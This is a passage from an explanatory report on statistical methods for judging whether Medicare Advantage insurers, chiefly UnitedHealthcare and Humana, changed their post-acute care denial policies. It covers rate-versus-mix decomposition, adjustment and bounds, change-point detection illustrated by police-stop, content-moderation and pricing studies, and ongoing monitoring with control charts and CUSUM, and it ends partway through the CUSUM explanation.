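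UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose 14.1 percentage points from 2019 to 2022. Higher denial rates within facility types account for 14.0 of those points, whether weighted by the 2019 or the 2022 mix of facility types. At its 2019 rates, the company would have denied about 28,600 of its 2022 requests. It denied about 74,500, or 2.6 times as many. The standard error of that ratio is roughly 0.01, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

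Humana's overall denial rate also rose between 2019 and 2022, by 3.8 points, but this was because skilled nursing, which it seldom denied, shrank from 72% to 61% of its requests. Humana denied a smaller share of requests for skilled nursing and inpatient rehabilitation in 2022 than in 2019, and a somewhat larger share for long-term acute care hospitals. Together, these changes would have lowered its overall rate by 1.3 points if the mix of requests had stayed the same. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that both companies had become stricter.

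CVS shows the reverse pattern. Its overall post-acute denial rate rose by only 1.8 points, but it denied a larger share of requests for every type of facility. Those increases added 2.6 points to the overall rate, and a shift in requests toward skilled nursing offset 0.8 points of that.

The choice of baseline year can change the answer more than the choice of weights. Humana's rate effect up to 2022 is −1.3 points measured from 2019, but +5.7 points measured from 2020. In 2020 its denial rates fell sharply for all three types, for example from 57.3% to 39.9% for long-term acute care hospitals. The rate effect that year was −6.6 points, but the overall rate barely moved because the mix effect was +6.0. (The Subcommittee describes a slight increase in the overall rate, but its table implies a slight fall, from 20.7% to 20.2%.) The Subcommittee's finding that Humana's denial rate for long-term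 acute care hospitals rose by 54% also uses 2020 as its starting point. Compared with 2019, the increase was 7%. The baseline matters much less for UnitedHealthcare, whose rate effect from 2020 to 2022 was 12.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise in its overall denial rate.

### How much hidden severity would it take?

Facility type is a coarse stratum. Requests for skilled nursing cover both patients who plainly need it and patients who might manage at home, and the decomposition would wrongly count growth in the second group as a rate effect.

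Coarse strata can even reverse a conclusion. The Danish statistician Westergaard studied 341 deaths among doctors between 1815 and 1870, an example that Keiding and Clayton reproduce. National death rates by age implied 301 deaths, so doctors appeared to die 13% more often than other men. But most doctors lived in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where people died younger. Separate death rates for each kind of place raised the expected number to 392, which meant that doctors died 13% less often. Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing, but the Senate table can't be divided any further.

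A sensitivity calculation can still show how large a hidden change would have to be. Suppose UnitedHealthcare received only two kinds of skilled nursing requests, clear and borderline, and always denied 0.5% of the clear ones and 20% of the borderline ones. If b is the borderline share, the overall rate is

0.5% + b × 19.5%

This equals the 1.4% of 2019 if b is about 5%, and the 12.6% of 2022 if b is about 62%. Borderline cases would have had to rise from about 10,000 requests to 169,000, while clear cases fell from about 206,000 to 103,000.

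The 20% denial rate for harder requests is an assumption. If those requests were so weak that the company always denied half of them, their share would have had to rise only from 1.8% to 24%. At a denial rate of 80%, the required rise is from 1.1% to 15%, which sounds much more plausible. But the share grows about thirteenfold in all three versions, because the proportional increase depends only on the denial rate for clear cases. Even if UnitedHealthcare never denied a clear case, the harder group's share would have had to grow ninefold in three years. A change that large in who needs nursing care would be hard to miss in other records, though a change in which patients hospitals send requests for might be less noticeable.

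### The dispute over whether patients changed

The Subcommittee saw no sign that Medicare Advantage enrollees had come to need less post-acute care during the period, and it cited two sets of evidence. The first was an analysis of payments to skilled nursing facilities by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. For each year from 2019 to 2021, the Commission found that patients in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare differed too little in age, other illnesses and ability to function independently for those differences to explain why private plans paid less. The second was a set of 2021 figures published by the insurers' lobbying group AHIP, in which Medicare Advantage had a slightly larger share of people over 75 and a slightly smaller share who described their health as very good or excellent.

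Both comparisons are between the two programs in the same year, so the gap could stay the same even if both programs changed. Neither covers 2022, when UnitedHealthcare's denial rate was highest, and neither isolates UnitedHealthcare's enrollees. An analysis of payments to nursing facilities is also a poor guide to the patients insurers turned away. More basically, the evidence is about people, but the denial rate is calculated from requests, which can change while the population stays equally healthy. For example, hospitals may start requesting nursing care for patients they would once have sent home.

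The pandemic gave hospitals reasons to send more doubtful requests. The government suspended the rule that patients must spend three days in a hospital before Medicare will cover skilled nursing. It also suspended a limit on the mix of patients that inpatient rehabilitation facilities may treat, and the lower payment rate that long-term acute care hospitals receive for some patients. The Subcommittee notes that Medicare Advantage plans did not have to follow all these rules or their suspension, so the effect on requests to private insurers is uncertain. If hospitals did send more doubtful requests, denial rates should have started to rise in 2020. At UnitedHealthcare, the denial rates for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care fell slightly that year and rose steeply in 2021 and 2022, but the rate for skilled nursing rose in 2020, from 1.4% to 4.1%.

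Humana's figures are harder to interpret because the company repeatedly suspended prior authorization for skilled nursing during 2020, 2021 and early 2022 in parts of the country where hospital beds were short. It sometimes did the same for the other two types. Its skilled nursing requests fell from about 80,000 in 2019 to 50,000 in 2020. Some of that decline was probably unrelated to Humana, since patients in traditional Medicare were also using less skilled nursing, and their use had fallen by a similar amount in the two years before the pandemic.

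UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that patients and families had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic. But home health care use in traditional Medicare was 1.3% lower in 2022 than in 2021. A preference for home care also would not readily explain more denials. The patients most able to recover at home generally have the weakest case for a nursing facility, so if they stopped asking, the remaining requests should have been easier to approve. The company also pointed to Medicare's 100-day limit on nursing stays and the charge patients pay after day 20, but those rules date from 1983 and did not change during the period, so they cannot explain a change in 2021 or 2022. The Subcommittee could not determine how many home health requests came from patients whom UnitedHealthcare had first refused a place in a nursing facility.

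Staff of the payment commission suggested that some people stay in traditional Medicare to avoid prior authorization, which could gradually change who enrolls in private plans. The Subcommittee replied that this might apply to cancer or psychiatric treatment, where people know what care they will need, but that most post-acute care follows an unplanned event such as a fall or a stroke. That is a good reply about enrollment, but it does not address which patients hospitals request care for, which is the harder part of the question.

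### Adjustment with case records

The most detailed comparisons need records of individual requests. In June 2026, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), recommended that CMS regularly collect such records. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

Strata become too small to use one by one when each request has many features. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives, both of which estimate the denial rate the old policy would have produced on the new requests.

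An analyst can use regression to separate changed cases from changed decisions. The analyst fits a model g(x) to the earlier year's records to estimate the probability of denial for a request with features x, then applies it to every request from the later year. The average of these predictions is the denial rate expected under the old policy. The difference between the actual later rate and this expected rate is the part of the change that the recorded features do not explain.

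Reweighting uses the old decisions themselves. The analyst gives each earlier request the weight

a(x) = share of later requests with features x ÷ share of earlier requests with features x

and computes the earlier denial rate with these weights. In the example with easy and hard requests, each earlier hard request gets a weight of 2 and each earlier easy one a weight of 0.67. The weighted rate is 15%, exactly what an unchanged policy would have produced.

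Either method fails if its model is wrong, and the two can be combined for protection:

expected rate = average of g(x) over later requests + average of a(x) × (y − g(x)) over earlier requests

Here y is 1 if the insurer denied the request and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects for the prediction model's errors on the old cases. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues show that the result is right if either the prediction model or the weights are right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

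Economists have used a related technique, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, since 1973. It fits a separate linear regression to each group or year. Differences in the average features make up the explained part, and differences in the coefficients, which describe how each feature affects the outcome, make up the rest. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that it gives the same numbers as Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no, the features are categories, and the regressions are ordinary linear ones with the two years' coefficients averaged. Analysts can use other reference coefficients, such as those from one year alone or from a regression on the pooled data, and *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several. An auditor should report results for more than one choice. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences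 in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that standard ways of splitting flexible machine-learning models into additive parts can attribute a difference to the wrong source.

A common shortcut is to fit a single regression to both years with one extra term for the later year. This assumes that the policy shifted by the same amount for every kind of request. Humana's denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019 for two types of facility and higher for the third, but a single term would have shown only one small decrease.

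None of these methods works for requests that have no counterpart in the earlier year. When UnitedHealthcare began to require authorization for some home health services, there were no earlier decisions on those services, so any "expected" denial rate that a regression produced for them would be a guess. The analyst should remove such requests and report them separately. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues must also assume that no unrecorded factor changed between the two periods and influenced both the features and the outcome.

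### How adjustment goes wrong

Even with detailed records, unrecorded differences in severity remain the main threat to these methods. If more of the stroke patients could manage with help at home but the records don't show it, every method above will count the extra denials as a change in the insurer's decisions.

Changes in record-keeping can shift outcome statistics even when neither the patients nor the decisions have changed. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital, the Princess Royal, whose ratio of observed to expected deaths (times 100) rose from 105 to 130 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed about the same, but expected deaths had fallen. According to the records, patients had fewer additional illnesses than before, yet they were staying in the hospital longer. Staff had begun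 recording fewer diagnoses per patient, which made the same patients look less likely to die. A review of case notes found no significant concerns about the quality of care.

Mohammed and Stevens recommend plotting observed and expected numbers separately before interpreting their ratio. In UnitedHealthcare's post-acute figures, expected denials rose with the volume of requests, from about 22,200 to 28,600. The ratio was high because observed denials more than tripled.

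Adjusting for recorded diagnoses can mislead in Medicare Advantage because insurers are paid more for sicker members. Federal audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan found that both frequently exaggerated members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). UnitedHealth disputes the broader accusation and says an external audit of its home visit program found medical records to support almost 97% of the diagnoses (Parduhn, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*, 2026). If recorded illness becomes more inflated over time, patients listed as seriously ill in the later year will on average be healthier than those listed the same way before. An insurer with an unchanged policy would then deny more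 of them, and an analyst who adjusted for diagnoses would wrongly conclude that it had become stricter.

Even accurate records can mean different things in different places. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the "constant risk fallacy", the assumption that a risk factor has the same relation to the outcome everywhere. In English hospital data, the effects of other illnesses and of emergency admission varied considerably between hospitals, probably because the hospitals coded and admitted patients differently. The same mistake is possible with requests for treatment, because a hospital that applies for rehabilitation only when it expects approval submits different stroke patients from one that applies for everybody. This matters most when comparing insurers, but it can also distort comparisons of one insurer over time if doctors change how they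 use the process. The distortion is not always large. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites evidence that leaving out other illnesses moved the death ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of English hospital organizations.

Another mistake is to adjust for something the policy itself changed. Inspectors found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers, denied 14% of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, while insurers' own staff denied 11%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*. Suppose an insurer hands all its requests to a contractor that is 3 points stricter than its own staff, so its denial rate rises by 3 points. If the analyst stratifies by reviewer, the rate within each stratum stays the same and the calculation attributes the entire rise to a change in mix, although hiring the contractor was the policy change.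 The reviewer's identity is useful for finding out how a shift happened, but it should not be among the features that define like cases.

Keiding and Clayton give the general rule that an analyst may adjust for the causes of the exposure under study but not for its effects. The numbers in a table do not show which variables are causes and which are effects. They credit this point to Simpson, who in 1951 gave two examples with identical figures, one about a medical treatment and one about playing cards that a baby had dirtied. He showed that adjustment was right in the first example and wrong in the second.

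The same rule limits what can be concluded from Humana's mix effect of +5.1 points. Part of the fall in skilled nursing requests came from Humana's own decision to stop reviewing some of them. The decomposition correctly shows that Humana was not denying a larger share of the skilled nursing or rehabilitation requests it reviewed, but it does not show that the change came from patients.

### Bounds when the strata are missing

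The necessary breakdown often does not exist. An analyst can then calculate the smallest and largest policy changes consistent with the known figures, instead of guessing a single value.

Suppose the Subcommittee had obtained UnitedHealthcare's full figures for 2019 but only the overall post-acute denial rate for 2022, which was 22.8%. Depending on the mix of requests in 2022, the 2019 policy could have produced any rate from 1.4%, if every request was for skilled nursing, to 53.7%, if every request was for long-term acute care. Since 22.8% is within that range, the overall rate alone would not prove that decisions had changed.

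A modest assumption narrows the range considerably. In 2019 the two more expensive types of facility made up 16% of requests. Suppose the analyst is confident that their combined share in 2022 was between 10% and 25%. The old policy would then have produced a rate of at most 0.75 × 1.4% + 0.25 × 53.7% = 14.5%, if all the expensive requests were for long-term acute care, and at least 0.90 × 1.4% + 0.10 × 43.6% = 5.6%, if they were all for rehabilitation. Stricter decisions must therefore account for between 8.3 and 17.1 points of the 2022 rate. The full table gives 14.0 points. The bounds are wide but exclude zero, and anyone who disagrees with the assumed range can repeat the calculation with a different one.

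Bounds also help when case severity may have changed within a facility type and no table breaks requests down by severity. If UnitedHealthcare's policy had not changed, the number of requests it approved would depend only on how many approvable requests it received. For inpatient rehabilitation, requests rose by a third between 2019 and 2022, but the number the company did not deny fell from about 19,400 to 13,300. If the policy was unchanged, hospitals must have sent about a third fewer approvable requests while the company's enrollment was growing. For long-term acute care hospitals, the number not denied fell by 62%, from about 3,600 to 1,400.

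Skilled nursing had the most striking increase in its denial rate, but this test is least informative there. The company approved about 238,000 nursing requests in 2022, up from 212,000 in 2019, but it also received 57,000 more requests. If the 2019 policy would have refused 55% of those additional requests, they could explain the entire rise in the denial rate from 1.4% to 12.6%.

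## Dating a change in past records

In the comparisons so far, an analyst picked the two years to compare, and the choice affected the result. In 2022, Humana looked slightly more lenient than in 2019 but considerably stricter than in 2020. Retrospective change-point detection instead searches a whole past series for the date when it changed most clearly. It needs figures for many periods, preferably months. It should run on the denial rate within a stratum or on a standardized rate, because a change in the case mix would otherwise produce a change point even if the policy stayed the same.

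### One rate or two

Suppose an insurer received 1,000 skilled nursing requests a month for a year and denied 1,320 of the 12,000, or 11%. The analyst fits that single rate to all twelve months. She then splits the year after January, fits one rate to January and another to the remaining months, and measures how much better the two rates fit the monthly counts than the single rate did. She repeats this for each of the 11 possible splits and keeps the one that improves the fit most.

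The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed denials under a given rate. For x denials among n requests, the best-fitting rate is x/n. Its log-likelihood, leaving out a constant that cancels later, is

ℓ(x, n) = x ln(x/n) + (n − x) ln(1 − x/n)

Let Xₖ and Nₖ be the denials and requests up to the end of month k, and X and N the totals for the year. The likelihood-ratio statistic for a split after month k is

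LR(k) = 2 × [ℓ(Xₖ, Nₖ) + ℓ(X − Xₖ, N − Nₖ) − ℓ(X, N)]

De and Mukherjee (2020), in *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data*, derive this statistic for a series of yes-or-no outcomes. *A procedure for the change point problem in parametric models* (2011) covers periods with different numbers of cases, as real insurers have. The monthly denials below are invented.

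| Month | Denials | LR for a split after this month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 98 | 1.7 |
| February | 104 | 2.0 |
| March | 95 | 5.0 |
| April | 101 | 6.9 |
| May | 107 | 7.1 |
| June | 96 | 11.9 |
| July | 99 | 17.0 |
| August | 121 | 13.1 |
| September | 128 | 7.5 |
| October | 118 | 6.5 |
| November | 125 | 3.5 |
| December | 128 | – |

The best split comes after July, with a denial rate of 10.0% before and 12.4% after. That alone proves little, because two rates always fit better than one, as *Fast likelihood-based change point detection* (2023) notes. The analyst needs a threshold for how much better the fit must be to count as evidence of a change.

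If she had named the end of July in advance, a threshold of 3.84 would be enough, since the statistic exceeds that value only 5% of the time when the policy is unchanged. But she tried 11 dates and kept the most favorable. A threshold of about 8 keeps the risk of a false alarm anywhere in the year below 5%. The observed value of 17.0 is well above that, and the chance of a value that high in a year with no policy change is less than 1 in 2,000, provided the requests are independent of one another.

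The analyst can also find the threshold by simulation. De and Mukherjee show that once the total number of denials is fixed, their distribution across an unchanged series doesn't depend on the true denial rate. She can therefore simulate thousands of unchanged years with 1,320 denials each and see how large the highest LR usually is. In De and Mukherjee's simulations with counts, such tests performed well with as few as 10 periods. The tests outperformed the usual large-sample formulas most when the change was near the start or end of the series, and a recent policy change would be near the end.

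### Several changes in one series

A series covering several years may contain more than one change. Binary segmentation, the simplest extension of single-change detection, finds the best single split, then searches each side for another, and stops when no further split passes the threshold.

Binary segmentation can miss a policy that an insurer adopts and later drops. For example, an insurer might receive 200 requests a month for 36 months and deny 10% in the first year, 14% in the second and 10% in the third. The best single split separates one year at 10% from two years averaging 12%, and its likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) is only 6.5. This is below the threshold of 7.2, so binary segmentation stops and reports no change. Two splits together have an LR of 24.7, above the 14.3 required for two changes.

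An exact search compares every possible set of change points. For 36 months there are about 34 billion sets, but dynamic programming avoids going through them one at a time. Let C(s, t) be the cost of describing months s + 1 to t with one rate, which is −2 times the log-likelihood, and let β be a penalty for each additional segment. The lowest total cost for the first t months is then

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s, t) + β]

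with F(0) = −β. The formula works because any division of the first t months ends with a last segment, and the months before that segment must themselves be divided in the cheapest way. The computer has to evaluate just 666 segments.

In *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced PELT, a faster exact search that discards dates that can never be the last change point. They tried it on hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic, which alternate between stormy winters and calm summers. PELT found 17 changes between 2005 and 2012, while binary segmentation found 6 and missed every transition between 2008 and 2012. A series of monthly denial figures is so short that an exact search takes almost no time, so there is little reason to use an approximate method such as binary segmentation.

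These methods return a date but no measure of its uncertainty. Bayesian methods give a probability for each possible date. In the twelve-month example, if exactly one change occurred and every date was equally likely beforehand, the probability is about 79% for the end of July, 12% for the end of August and 6% for the end of June. An auditor should therefore report a change between early summer and early fall, most likely around August 1. With several changes, the uncertainty is harder to express because the number of changes is also uncertain.

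Finer data, such as daily figures, can narrow the window for a change to days or weeks, but they rarely identify the exact day. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018) point out in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* that even in simple models, the error in an estimated date, counted in observations, does not shrink to zero as a series gets longer.

### Choosing the penalty and the shortest segment

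The penalty, β, controls how many change points the method reports. Raising it removes false change points caused by noise, but raising it too far also removes real ones. The most common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which sets β = p ln n, where n is the number of observations and p is the number of quantities that each new change point adds to the model.

The BIC penalty requires judgment about the values of p and n. A new change point adds a rate and a date, so p could be 2, but Truong and colleagues use a version that counts only the rate, so that p is 1. And n could be the 12 months or the 12,000 requests. Depending on these choices, the BIC threshold in the example ranges from 2.5 to 18.8, and the change after July would be rejected at the highest threshold. An auditor who wants a known false-alarm rate should set the penalty by simulation. She should also rerun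 the search over a range of penalties and report which change points remain. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) offers a method for rerunning the search.

The binomial formula understates the normal variation in a large insurer's denial rate. At a denial rate of 10%, chance moves the monthly rate by about 0.9 points with 1,000 requests a month, but by only about 0.1 points with 100,000. Real denial rates vary more than that because holidays, new staff and backlogs all shift them slightly, and a test based on the formula would mark many of these shifts as change points. The analyst should instead estimate the normal month-to-month variation from a period with no apparent policy change and scale the statistic accordingly.

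The analyst must also set a minimum segment length. Requiring at least three months between changes prevents the method from building a segment around one odd month, but it also prevents the method from detecting a change in the last two months or a trial that lasted less than three months.

When figures exist for many services, De and Mukherjee recommend testing each series separately and correcting for the number of tests. In their simulations, when only a few series had changed, this detected changes far more often than a single test on all the series combined. A new rule for rehabilitation hospitals, for example, would affect only one of dozens of services.

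### Seasons, persistence and gradual rollouts

The formula assumes that the rate varies only by chance between change points, but seasonal patterns violate this assumption. If hospitals send more doubtful requests from August until winter every year, the rate will rise each August and drop each winter, and the search will report both as change points. Seasonal swings can also hide a real change in the opposite direction. The usual remedy is to estimate a typical level for each calendar month, subtract it, and search the remainder, which takes several years of data. With only one year of data, nobody could tell whether the August rise in the example was seasonal.

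Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation, because a backlog or a temporary reviewer affects more than one month. If the random deviations in the example had a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next, the gap between the two averages would have about twice the variance it would have if the months were independent. Correcting for this would reduce the LR from 17.0 to about 8.5, barely above the threshold.

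The global temperature record shows how much autocorrelation can matter. Some researchers have reported that warming, which sped up around 1974, surged again in later decades. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) reports that the later surge is no longer statistically significant once the model allows for autocorrelation of about 0.53, and that it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

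*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two remedies. The analyst can include autocorrelation in the model, or predict each month from the previous ones and search the prediction errors for changes. Both require an estimate of the autocorrelation, which is hard to get when there is a real shift. After a lasting rise in denials, neighboring months resemble each other because the policy changed. An analyst who overlooks this will overestimate the autocorrelation and mistake the shift for ordinary persistence.

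Operators often introduce software one region or hospital at a time, so outcomes change gradually instead of all at once. If a rollout takes six months, a search for a single split will usually put the date near the middle, about three months after the first office switched over. A search that allows several splits, with a low penalty for each, may report the same rollout as a series of separate changes. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) say in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* that almost all existing methods perform poorly when the level drifts between abrupt changes or the noise is autocorrelated.

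### Eight years of police stops

Ferreira and colleagues' study of police stops in New York is the closest precedent for using these methods to find unannounced policy changes. Under the city's stop-question-and-frisk program, officers could stop and question pedestrians. The researchers took their daily counts for 2006 to 2013 from the police's published record of every stop.

They first removed outliers (days far from a moving average), then rescaled the counts to lie between 0 and 1, and finally smoothed the series with a filter that fits a curve to a moving window of days. Their program, Tetra, then used dynamic programming to find the most probable set of change points under a Bayesian model. The model gave every date the same prior probability of a change, started from a rough estimate of the number of changes, and required each segment to last at least 15 days.

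The table sorts Tetra's 31 change points by year and by the cause the researchers gave.

| Year | Season | Unusual inputs | Announced policy | Unannounced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2011 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

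The seasonal changes were slight drops in summer and near the end of the year. "Unusual inputs" were events that changed who was on the street. On October 29, 2012, as Hurricane Sandy arrived, officers made 193 stops, compared with a daily average of 1,147 the week before. The researchers linked a rise on September 22, 2011 to the Occupy Wall Street protests, which had begun five days earlier. They traced a drop that began on March 26, 2012 to the one announced policy change, which was more training and different staffing in "high impact" zones.

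They attributed the other eight to unannounced policy by elimination, but Tetra had no figures for pedestrians, reported crimes or officers on patrol, so a change in any of these could be mistaken for a policy change. A new policy that happened to start in June could also be wrongly classed as seasonal. The seasonal classification is inconsistent too, because a regular summer dip should appear every year and the study lists no summer change in 2009 or 2013.

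False alarms are also counted as policy changes, and the paper gives no error rates. One spurious change point a year would add up to eight, the same as the number of unannounced policy changes. Smoothing adds to this concern because each smoothed value shares raw data with its neighbors, which adds autocorrelation. The paper also reports a change point on November 10, 2012, 12 days after the one for the hurricane, without explaining how this is possible with a 15-day minimum gap.

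The evidence is much better for 2013. Three successive drops that year cut daily stops to about a tenth of their January level, which no plausible change in the number of pedestrians could explain. The share of stops that led to an arrest also had three change points, close to the same dates. During the year, a court ruled the program unconstitutional and a leading candidate for mayor campaigned against it. Police almost certainly changed how they decided whom to stop, but the counts can't show whether commanders ordered the change or officers became more cautious on their own.

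A stricter version of the study would remove the seasonal pattern before searching for a change. It would also set the list of outside events, and the longest delay allowed between an event and a change, before anyone saw the results. If an analyst accepts any of 30 newsworthy events a year as the cause of a change and allows a delay of up to five days, the matching dates can cover 180 days of the year. About half of all randomly chosen dates would then have an "explanation".

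### Later studies of prices, moderation and detention

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with far more data in *When Transparency Falls Short*. European law requires large online platforms to report each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database. The researchers analyzed 1.58 billion of these reports from eight platforms between March and October 2024 to see whether moderation changed around the European elections. They ran PELT, a change-point detection algorithm, on the daily number of decisions and on the delay between a post and its moderation.

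The researchers found no notable change tied to the elections. The most common change points in the number of decisions were June 29, on five platforms, and July 19, on three. The researchers then looked for events on or just before those dates. They connected the first to new EU sanctions against Belarus and the second to the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update. A shared date suggests a shared cause, but that cause could also be a change in how platforms report to the database. Like the police records, the database contains only the actions taken. Without the number of posts that platforms reviewed and left alone, nobody can calculate a removal rate.

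The reports state whether a decision was automated, and this helped to explain one spike. On September 30, YouTube took down an unusual number of fraudulent advertisements, and people made all of those decisions, unlike on ordinary days.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) estimates when German gas stations adopted pricing software, which the stations did not disclose. For each station, the researchers searched for the week with the strongest break in each of three measures: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. A break in one measure could have many causes, and 13,133 of the 16,027 stations had at least one significant break. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if two measures broke within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified.

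Some of these could be coincidence, since three dates drawn at random from the three years of data would include two within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time. But most of the breaks fell in mid-2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available in Germany, and random dates would not cluster in that period. This agreement with outside evidence is the best argument for the method, because the researchers had no list of actual adopters to check it against.

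Their results also show that an outcome can lag a change in software. In areas with two stations that both adopted the software, profit margins began to rise only about a year later. Dating the adoption from margins alone would therefore have put it about a year too late.

Because outsiders seldom know the true dates, error rates for these methods come mostly from simulations. Killick and colleagues, for instance, counted a change as found if the estimate fell within 10 observations of the true date, and counted every other detection as false. An auditor can run a similar test on real data by adding artificial rises of known size to a stretch of an insurer's records with no apparent change. She can then judge how far to trust the method on that insurer from the share of rises it finds and the number of changes it reports where she added none.

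Changes in software and changes in outcomes need separate dates, as a risk assessment tool at the US immigration agency ICE shows. The tool recommends whether to detain or release people. The Intercept (2020) reported an analysis by two legal organizations, which found that the tool recommended detention without bond for 53% of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and 2017, and for 97% from June 2017 to September 2019. ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit* says that the tool lost its ability to recommend release in mid-2017. However, case records suggest that officers had begun to depart from its release recommendations in February 2017. Monthly detention figures could therefore have shown a change about four months before the software changed.

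### Why annual figures cannot date a software release

An annual rate is an average over everything that happened in the year. If a denial rate jumps from r₀ to r₁ after a fraction f of the year, and requests arrive evenly, the annual rate is

R = f × r₀ + (1 − f) × r₁

In the twelve-month example, R is 11%. Suppose the insurer denied 10% of requests the year before and 12.4% the year after. Solving for f gives (12.4 − 11) / (12.4 − 10) = 0.58, which puts the change around August 1, matching the monthly data.

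That answer depends entirely on assuming a single sudden change. The same three annual rates would result if the insurer became slightly stricter on January 1 and stricter again a year later, or if its denial rate rose gradually from month to month. Annual data cannot distinguish these histories. Even if the assumption is right, sampling error at 12,000 requests a year makes the date uncertain by about three and a half months in either direction.

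UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 12.6% in 2022, and in early 2021 the company tested its model for approving requests automatically. The model could have raised denials, but the timing fits equally well with any new guideline, training course or contractor introduced in 2021 or early enough in 2022 to affect that year's rate.

An analyst who knows the release date from another source can test that one date, using the lower threshold of 3.84. Such dates are hard to get. Abraham and Bucknall mention recent techniques for detecting silent updates to a commercial model from the outside, but the public has no access to an insurer's internal system. The quarterly totals that Medicare Advantage insurers file with the government could narrow a change to about three months if it was large enough to show in a total for all services.

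## Monitoring new results as they arrive

A search for change points works on a finished series. A regulator who wants to catch an unannounced policy change early has to make a new judgment each month, using only the figures available so far.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A single ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the policy is unchanged, but repeated testing raises the risk. If a regulator tests each month's denial rate separately against the old rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. She could instead pool all requests since January and test the growing total each month. Successive totals share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 20% after a year. If she kept testing indefinitely, she would eventually get a false alarm.

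In the 1990s, one scheme for monitoring heart surgeons compared each surgeon's latest patients with all earlier ones after every operation, using a 1% significance level. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, point out that such a scheme has no meaningful false-alarm rate, and that its designers had admitted it was not a formal test. The scheme also added every new result to the baseline, so it could have missed a slow decline. An auditor who keeps re-estimating an insurer's normal denial rate from recent months would miss a gradual tightening for the same reason.

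### Control charts and funnel plots

The oldest remedy is the control chart, which plots each period's result against two fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the expected value. If the process hasn't changed, a result exceeds the upper limit about once in 1,000 periods. For an insurer that receives 1,000 requests a month and normally denies 10%, the limits are about 7.2% and 12.8%.

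These limits are too wide to catch a moderate shift quickly. In the invented twelve-month series used earlier to date a change, the denial rate rose from 10% to 12.4% after July. The upper limit is 128.5 denials a month, and the highest count after the change was 128, so the chart would not have raised an alarm in any of the five months. The chart compares each month with the limits separately, so five high months in a row don't trigger an alarm unless at least one of them exceeds the upper limit.

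A funnel plot compares many organizations in the same period by plotting each one's rate against its number of cases, with limits that narrow as the number of cases grows. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) used one to compare changes in the rate of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, where chance alone would have put about eight. Perhaps half of the outliers were therefore flukes, and the plot could not show which ones.

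Funnel plots can also be slow to reveal a change. Woodall and Steiner warn in *Debate* that adding up data over a long period before plotting them can delay detection.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial production. The analyst first chooses a shift worth detecting, such as a rise in the denial rate from 5% to 10%. Each decision then receives a score W, the logarithm of its probability under the shifted policy divided by its probability under the old one. The running sum is

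Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

and the chart raises an alarm when X reaches a threshold h.

For a shift in the denial rate from 5% to 10%, each denial adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the sum, and each approval adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. While the insurer denies 5% of requests, the sum falls by an average of 0.017 per request and stays close to zero. Once the insurer denies 10%, the sum rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per request.

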